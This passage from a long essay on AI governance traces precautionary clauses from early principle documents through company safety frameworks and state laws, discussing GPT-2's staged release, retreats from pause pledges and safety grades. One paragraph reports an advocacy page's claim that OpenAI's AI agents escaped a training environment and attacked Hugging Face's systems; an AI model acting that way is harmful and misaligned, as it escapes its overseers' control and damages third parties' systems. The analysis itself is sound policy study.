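Departments also assess their own projects. Publishing the assessments gives some protection against generous scoring, as does review by outside experts, which Government of Canada guidance from 2025 requires at levels 2 to 4. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it. But even the highest score does not rule a system out. The scale was made for benefit claims and visa applications, and its top level does not distinguish between severe harm to one family and a failure that kills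 thousands of people.

The table below compares the main clauses.

| Document | Trigger | Required action | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, engineers' code, 2017 | Potential safety impacts of research | Anticipate them and take due precautions | Voluntary |
| The Public Voice, 2018 | Human control no longer possible | Terminate the system | Voluntary, worded as an obligation |
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist | A promise by OpenAI |
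| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2019 | None needed | Encourage research on AGI and superintelligence | Voluntary, "should" |
| EU expert group, guidelines, 2019 | Risks from an AI system | Mitigate in proportion to their size | Voluntary |
| OECD principles, 2019 | None needed | Manage risk throughout a system's life | Non-binding on governments |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Possible harm | Assess risk and prevent the harm | Non-binding on governments |
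| Industry council, 2017 | New rules that may impede AI | Governments use caution | A request |
| Vought, 2020 | Regulation that needlessly hampers AI | Agencies avoid it | Instruction to federal agencies |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2019 | Plan to automate a decision | Assess, publish, apply the duties for the level | Mandatory for departments |

Officials had to follow only two of these documents, Vought's memorandum and the Canadian directive. Each came from an office with authority over other parts of its own government, and neither required private developers to be cautious.

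### Surveys of the guidelines

Most of the 27 sets of AI principles compared in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Of the 27 sets, 13 came from universities, non-profits and associations, 4 from governments and 10 from companies. The researchers chose keywords for ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence, and used a language-processing program to find words with similar meanings. They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any of these words.

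Keyword searching is a rough method. Zeng and colleagues point out that "race" may refer to an arms race or to a person's ethnicity, and that "self-improvement" is a danger in the Asilomar principles but a virtue in the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's guidelines for researchers. Keyword searching can also miss relevant clauses. For example, the European Parliament's phrase "AI could surpass human intellectual capacity" contains none of the original keywords for the topic. But these errors are unlikely to overturn the finding, because most of the documents were about fairness, privacy and similar matters.

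Their paper recommended long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence. It may have influenced the Beijing principles, which include the same recommendation and whose drafting Yi Zeng later led.

Zeng and colleagues also quote a 2017 principle document in which IBM stated that "cognitive systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". Even with the qualifier "realistically", this is a strong assumption about an upper limit on AI, at least for agency. Yet Guruduth Banavar of IBM endorsed the Asilomar norm against such assumptions in the same year.

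In the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) wrote that none of the guidelines he reviewed discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". He had searched academic databases and Google for guidelines no more than five years old and selected 21 that covered AI ethics broadly, leaving out most corporate policies and documents specifically about robots. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them.

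This is wrong as it stands. His sample includes the Asilomar principles, which mention "catastrophic or existential risks" in principle 21, the Beijing principles, which have a clause on the risks of superintelligence, and the OpenAI Charter, which is about making AGI safe.

Hagendorff's counting rule may partly explain this. He recorded an issue only if a document explicitly discussed it in at least one paragraph, and Asilomar refers to existential risk in a few words of one sentence. But he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. By his count, the Asilomar list has 646 words, the Beijing principles 766 and the Charter 441, so the exception should have covered all three. He may have been thinking mainly of a malevolent AGI, which none of the three describes. His table of issues has no row for AGI or existential risk, so he did not test this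 claim as he tested the others. A defensible version of the claim would be that none of the 21 guidelines explains how AI might threaten humanity's survival, while a few very short ones mention advanced AI's dangers.

Hagendorff suggested that the subject was missing because computer scientists had written most of the guidelines and "real" experts generally thought strong AI rather absurd. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues is evidence against this, since machine-learning researchers on average expected AI to outperform people at every task within decades. A simpler explanation is that organisations wrote about the problems they already had. Superintelligence did not yet exist, but a bank using AI to assess loans in 2018 could be sued for discrimination.

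The larger survey by Jobin and colleagues supports this. In the 84 documents they examined, harm mostly meant discrimination, invasion of privacy or bodily injury. Some documents required developers to avoid harm regardless of the benefits, while others called for balancing risks against benefits. Only the first approach resembles strong precaution. Of the documents, 24 were for the issuing organisation's own members or employees, 27 were for several groups, and 13 did not specify an audience.

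None of the three surveys shows how many principle documents contained a precautionary clause, because none treated precaution as a separate category. Zeng et al. and Hagendorff also excluded documents about robotics, including the European Parliament's resolution, which repeatedly invokes the precautionary principle. Jobin et al. did include the report behind that resolution.

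## Whether the early clauses changed what developers did

No law obliged private developers to follow the clauses they signed or published, so any effect had to come from other pressures. A company that breaks a public promise may lose the trust of customers and regulators. An engineer who thinks a launch is premature can quote the company's own charter to a manager, which is easier than arguing from personal conviction. A charter can also attract cautious recruits, who may make the company more careful than the charter requires. Officials can also later write a clause into binding rules.

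A clause can fail to change what a developer does. The public may not notice a broken promise, a manager may overrule an engineer who cites the clause, and legislators may treat a charter as a reason to leave the industry alone. The best evidence that a clause worked would be a decision that the clause called for, that required the developer to give something up, and that the developer would not have made without the clause, which is the hardest condition to establish.

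### The comparison with medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubted that principles would achieve much, because AI developers lacked what makes principles effective in medicine. Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies owe this duty mainly to their shareholders. Doctors can also draw on centuries of debate about what a good doctor does, and they revised their standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

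Medicine also has ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents, which turn a principle such as "do no harm" into rules for hospital wards. AI developers had no proven way to do this. A laboratory that wanted to follow Asilomar's norm of commensurate mitigation could not look up what other laboratories had counted as commensurate. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a programmer expelled from a professional society can carry on programming.

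Mittelstadt thought that fear for a company's reputation helps only while the public is watching, and that staff who put the public first often face serious personal consequences. A developer gives up nothing by signing a vague code and can earn trust at once. He also cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

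Drug companies and private hospitals have commercial motives too, but Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation stops them from putting profit before patients. That is true, but it suggests that regulation matters more than shared aims or a long history. A drug company tests its products mainly because regulators would otherwise refuse to approve them, whatever its chemists' moral tradition. If so, precaution can work in AI development without it first becoming a profession like medicine, as long as someone has the power to refuse approval. Mittelstadt's own proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

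### An experiment with software developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the effect of a professional code directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional societies in computing, had just updated its code for the first time since 1992. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 ethical dilemmas at work, each described in a short vignette. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

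They found no significant difference. Reviewing the code beforehand "did not appear to influence their responses", Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State News (2018).

The experiment had 168 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. If half of them saw the code and opinion on a vignette was evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 15 percentage points. Combining the 11 vignettes would narrow that margin but not eliminate it. The participants were also describing what they would do, without real deadlines or jobs at risk. Mittelstadt cites the experiment as showing that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions, but answers to imaginary dilemmas can't establish that.

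The result is only weak evidence about company strategy. The executives who decide when to release a model often helped write their company's principles, whereas a programmer who reads the ACM code is reading rules written by others. A charter may also work by giving colleagues, journalists or officials something to quote, which the experiment did not test. The result does count against the simplest hope for principle documents, which is that people who read them will behave better.

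In a smaller but more encouraging finding, reported by It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may be more scrupulous anyway. But if the effect is real, precautionary clauses are at a disadvantage, because they deal with harms that have not yet made the news.

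### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. It published a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and quoted its April 2018 Charter, in which it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

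OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had found that readers often believed the model's text and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

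Critics, including Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from checking its work. Withholding the full model also did not stop others from reproducing it. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of computing power. OpenAI had therefore delayed outside access to such a model by about six months, or less if someone had already copied it privately.

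OpenAI could not say that serious misuse was highly probable, so clause 8.2 of the Montreal Declaration, published ten weeks earlier, would not have recommended holding anything back. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, recalls that OpenAI was nervous because it was unsure of the effects on society, and calls this "a misplaced worry". The full model did turn out to be fairly harmless, but that does not make the delay a mistake, just as a clear scan does not show that a doctor was wrong to order it. During the nine-month delay, most researchers had to make do with smaller versions.

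The Charter's sentence on publishing is one of the better candidates for an early clause that influenced a decision, in this case OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The Charter came before the decision, OpenAI cited it at the time, and withholding the model drew real criticism. But much the same people wrote the Charter and withheld the model, and their worries about misuse could explain both. Later secrecy is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's choice to sell access to GPT-3 from 2020 without publishing its weights is consistent with the Charter but also with a wish to make money.

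Altman says OpenAI learned "iterative deployment" from the episode, meaning that it releases successively more capable systems so that society can adapt to each. In 2019 OpenAI treated uncertainty about a model's effects as a reason to withhold it, but under iterative deployment uncertainty is also a reason to release the model and find out. This works for harms that are gradual and reversible. It would not work for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and Altman accepts that iterative deployment cannot be the only safety strategy. In his 2026 principles, he also commits to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in.

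### Google's list of forbidden applications

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company committed to proceeding where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

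Google's withdrawal from Maven can't be credited to its AI principles, because it told staff on 1 June that it would not renew the contract and published the principles six days later. Employees had protested before either event, and Mittelstadt mentions their protest as a hopeful sign of what employees' moral convictions can do.

A better test came that October, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, but also that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, so it might have lost anyway. The principles may have contributed to the decision, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

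In February 2025 Google removed its list of forbidden applications. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security, among other things. Google kept the commitment to proceed where benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, and a reference to international law and human rights.

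Google kept its commitment to weigh benefits against risks and dropped its ban on weapons, which had become expensive. A company that estimates both the benefits and the risks itself can nearly always find that the benefits are greater. A weapons ban is harder to argue away, and the company loses contracts whenever an army wants to buy.

Other companies moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had banned military uses and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. "Banned" is too strong for Google, which said in 2018 that it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Still, all four companies became more willing to do military work within about two years, even though their principles were quite different. This suggests that government demand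 mattered more than what they had written.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its pledge to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to artificial general intelligence first. The pledge remained in the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website unchanged in late June 2026. The new principles that Altman published that April omit the pledge. Euronews reported that year that OpenAI had dropped it, which is true only of those principles.

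Those principles contain a milder statement. OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is only an expectation that it will pause alongside its rivals, whereas the Charter pledged that it would stop competing and help another developer succeed. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he does not mention the old pledge or explain its absence.

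The Charter had by then acquired a little legal backing. In October 2025 OpenAI needed California's attorney general not to object to its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. OpenAI could therefore breach the agreement by taking the Charter down, but the duty is only to publish it, and a rival seeking the help promised in the Charter is not a party to the agreement.

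Other terms do more for precaution. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the parent non-profit can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. These terms come close to the fiduciary duty that Mittelstadt found missing, and someone outside the company can enforce them.

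Critics doubt that the committee works. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page from October 2026, objects that nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, and it describes an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The overlap between the boards is a serious weakness because most of the directors who are supposed to put safety before profit also run the business. The incident is weaker evidence against the committee, because the agents were still in training and the committee's clearest power is to stop releases.

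OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the change in the filing for 2024, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked it to the restructuring. The change did not affect the Charter, whose statement of the mission never contained the word.

OpenAI came closest to the spirit of the pledge in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Altman also matched Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the three companies had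 already been working together on safety for several weeks. All three would keep competing, though, and none would give up its own project to help another.

Such cooperation carries a legal risk that OpenAI did not address in 2018. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. Four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI, and they based their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). An American company can normally choose on its own to stop competing, but the Charter also provides for "case-by-case agreements" with the rival, and the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors that restrain trade. To keep its promise, OpenAI would probably first need a lawyer's approval or a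 waiver.

Contracts have not proved permanent either. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft long contained a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles. Microsoft could at least refuse to change a contract, but nobody outside OpenAI can block a change to the Charter's pledge.

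### Company grades and the Asilomar signatories

Principle 5 of the Asilomar list was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, now grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. For the summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence from public documents and a questionnaire up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. It used the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

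| Company | Score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

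The grades are independent of the companies but not of the Asilomar principles. Stuart Russell, one of the seven experts, signed them, and another, Yi Zeng, led the drafting of the Beijing principles. Companies also score higher on the index for disclosing more. The five that answered the questionnaire took the top five places, and answering it was one of the indicators. A low grade can therefore mean that a company had weak safety practices or that it published little about them.

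The finding most relevant to Principle 5, and one that depends less on the experts' judgement, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached a dangerous level. Some of them cited what competitors might do, which is the pressure Principle 5 was meant to relieve. Russell, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's page for the index, says that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

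The retreat does not prove that the Asilomar principles had no effect, because companies might have behaved even worse without them. The first index appeared in November 2024, more than seven years after the conference, so there are no earlier grades to compare. The alternative is to compare companies by whether their leaders signed. The companies led by Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, who all signed, average 1.77 points, against 1.03 for the other six. OpenAI is among the six because Sam Altman's name is missing from the institute's 2018 list of prominent signatories, and counting it with the signatories' companies would widen the gap.

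That difference doesn't show that signing had an effect. People who already worried about AI were more likely both to sign and to spend money on safety afterwards. The three signatories' companies are American or British, while four of the other six are Chinese or French. The institute's questions about whistleblowing policies and published frameworks may suit some countries' companies better than others. With only three companies in the group, one of them can change the result. Anthropic has the highest score of all, and xAI, whose founder signed the same 23 principles, failed.

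McNamara and colleagues could randomize who saw the ACM code, but researchers can't do the same with AI companies' charters. Internal records would be the next best evidence. If minutes showed that a company was about to launch a product until someone quoted the charter, the clause would deserve much of the credit for stopping the launch. Companies rarely publish such minutes, and their public explanations, as with GPT-2 and the Pentagon contract, come from people who had an interest in appearing principled.

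## From proportionate effort to risk limits after ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It begins by quoting Principle 20 of the institute's own 2017 Asilomar principles, on managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and adds that this level of planning "is not happening". Its demands are stricter than anything in those principles. Developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. That confidence must be well justified, with stronger grounds for systems with larger "potential effects".

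### From effort to evidence

The letter keeps Asilomar's idea that precaution should grow with the stakes, but it requires greater justified confidence, whereas Principle 21, on commensurate mitigation, required greater effort. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on safeguards and still can't tell whether its next model would help someone make a biological weapon. It could fairly claim to have met Principle 21, but by the letter's standard it shouldn't build the model, because it hasn't gained any justified confidence. A company with a chess program could meet the letter's standard at almost no cost.

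The letter also replaces "expected impact" with "potential effects", which leaves out probability. Suppose system A has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and system B has a 0.001% chance of killing a million. The expected loss is 10 lives for both, so Principle 21 would require the same effort for each. The letter would require more confidence in the safety of B, because B could kill a thousand times as many people.

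Under Principle 21, a company that put the chance of disaster at one in a billion could cite its own estimate to justify doing very little. The letter would require the company to prove that estimate, with stronger proof for worse possible disasters.

The institute gave no formula for how fast confidence should rise. If the acceptable chance of disaster had to fall in proportion to the possible deaths, no system that could kill everyone would meet the letter's condition for going ahead. Huw Price's similar rule avoided this problem because it was about which risks people may ignore, while the letter is about when they may proceed.

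Elsewhere the letter sets a weaker standard. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in criminal trials, and it doesn't rise with the stakes. If a 1% doubt were too small to count as reasonable, a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone would pass, even though the expected loss is 80 million lives. A footnote cites the OECD principle against "unreasonable safety risk" as a legal precedent, but that principle is weaker still, because even a large and well-documented risk may be reasonable if the benefits are large enough.

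The letter is more specific than the Asilomar list about who judges the risks. Independent outside experts would audit the protocols, and decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports that in October 2023 scientists from China, North America and Europe went further. They wanted developers of the most advanced models to "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before release, that their systems would not cross certain red lines. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. This proposal combined strong precaution with a named judge, the regulators, which neither Asilomar nor Montreal had done.

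### Rules that tighten with capability

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called society's response to AI "incommensurate" with the possibility of rapid progress. They saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human-level abilities, but didn't claim to know how far or fast it would go. They therefore recommended policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed.

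Under such a rule, a government might name a milestone in advance, such as the ability to hack into a well-defended bank without human help, and attach duties to it. These could include outside testing and security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. Developers and regulators would then test each new model, and the duties would apply to any that reached the milestone.

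The earlier example of a government preparing for a dangerous system shows why a triggered rule needs no assumption about a capability ceiling. Preparing at once costs *c* whether or not the system arrives, so that decision depends on the probability *p* of its arrival. Under a triggered rule, the government pays *c* only if the system arrives, so the expected cost is *pc*, compared with *pL* for never preparing. The triggered rule has the lower expected cost whenever *c* is less than *L*, whatever the value of *p*. Legislators can therefore vote for the same law whether they put *p* at 90% or 2%.

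This assumes that the tests catch the capability before it does any damage. If they do so with probability *w*, the expected cost is *p*[*wc* + (1 − *w*)*L*], the same as for a government that waits for a warning. With *p* at 5%, *c* at 1 and *L* at 200, as before, the expected cost is about 0.15 if the tests work 99% of the time, but if they work only 90% of the time, the rule has no advantage over preparing at once. The triggered rule shifts the dispute from how capable AI will become to how good the tests are.

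Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the tests available in 2024 were not good enough. Tests could sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a model that fails a task in the laboratory may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. They recommended large safety margins, with the duties applying some way before a model reaches the milestone, and wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development.

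The promise to relax the rules when progress slows shouldn't extend to models that have already passed the milestone. A model that can break into banks remains just as dangerous even if nobody builds a better one for five years. Slower progress is, however, a good reason not to tighten the rules further.

Bengio and colleagues also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their plans "keep risks within acceptable limits". The developer would write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence and claims that others can try to refute. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk and hold developers liable if their claims proved false. The scheme is demanding only for powerful systems, since the developer of a weak one can argue that it can't do much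 harm.

For the most capable future systems, the article calls for "commensurate mitigations". The Asilomar principles had already used the word "commensurate", but the article specifies what governments should be ready to do: license development, restrict what the systems may do on their own, and halt development and deployment until adequate protections exist.

The article also asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety at the time. A fixed share is easier to check than commensurate effort, although a company could relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. A fixed share also doesn't depend on the size of the risk or on what the money can achieve. Nate Soares's objection to Principle 21 applies more strongly here, because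 the proposal calls for spending a third of the budget even if the last dollar prevents no harm. The better defence is that there was so little safety research that almost any plausible calculation would have justified more of it.

### The Seoul commitments

The day after *Science* published the article, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu among the 16. More organisations have joined since, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

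Each company promised to publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that the framework had to include thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated. If mitigation could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

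A threshold of this kind is a *risk limit*, a level of risk or dangerous capability beyond which a developer must stop or add safeguards. Unlike commensurate mitigation, it applies whatever the benefit. Suppose a company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will help someone kill more than 1,000 people. If the company estimates the chance at 1 in 5,000 and can't reduce it, the company must not release the model, even if it would earn $100 billion or cure a common disease. A company that only weighed expected benefits against expected harm would release it.

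But each company was to set its own limits, so a company that tolerated a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that tolerated a one-in-a-million chance could both comply. The European Commission's 2000 communication had left this choice to public authorities. The companies agreed at Seoul to consult governments about their thresholds, and 27 countries agreed to develop shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

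| Text | What changes | What it depends on | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principle 21, 2017 | Mitigation effort | Expected impact | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Confidence in safety | Potential effects | Outside experts |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Strictness of the rules | Measured capability | Governments |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Whether the company may proceed | The company's risk limit | The company, in consultation with others |

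### What the companies now promise

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

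The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report every three to six months that covers its models' risks and explains whether the benefits justify them. It recommends that developers make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is low, especially for the most capable systems, but this is among the recommendations it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

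It does promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is "strong evidence" that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

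These promises don't cover a close race against a careless rival. OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing had the same gap. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to one. The evidence requirements also make the promises less cautious. When Anthropic can't tell how advanced or careful its rivals are, neither promise takes effect, and the company has no duty under them to wait. This will often happen because rival laboratories keep such information secret.

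Anthropic's reason for the change is that one developer's pause may not make the world safer, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This could well be true of any single company, but the total risk can stay high if every company reasons this way. Suppose that five developers together create a 10% chance of disaster, and that if any one of them dropped out the chance would fall only to 9.5%, because the others would take over its customers and staff. Each can honestly conclude that it adds only half a percentage point of risk and that its safety research is worth more than that, so all five continue and the risk stays at 10%. The policy partly addresses this problem by requiring Anthropic to admit when the absolute risk is high, and its board and an independent trust to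 approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means that the industry's best-known risk limit depended from the beginning on what competitors did.

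OpenAI wrote one of its two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. It sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. A model in the third tier for cyberattacks, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Safeguards must be "proportionate to the level of risk", and if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework thus combines proportionality with a limit. However, its explicit ban covers only deployment, whereas the Seoul promise also covered development, and OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

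The same document contains the best practical version of capability caution in any of these texts. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of tests as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Canada's impact assessment does the opposite and gives the lowest score to unknown answers about risk.

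OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but the last one is easy to meet if the rival's safeguards are weak.

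Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In the September 2025 version, the company planned to review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached such a level, and extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind too recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if other developers adopted them. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation.

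### What the law requires

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Its introductory clauses contain both ideas from the Commission's 2000 communication. They recognise the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data, and they state that the scrutiny a model receives should be proportionate to its risks. Whether signatories may proceed with a model, however, depends on a fixed limit. They must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and they may go ahead only if the model stays within it.

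According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three American states have laws on the most capable models, and all of these laws centre on published safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws in detail.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers | Who sets the risk limit |
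|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Duties since August 2025 | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
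| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | The developer |

The state laws grew out of the companies' own policies. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states passed modest bills that mirrored industry practice, while the strictest bills failed. A company that has to publish a framework can still rewrite it, though it can no longer abandon it quietly. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause almost two months after California's law took effect.

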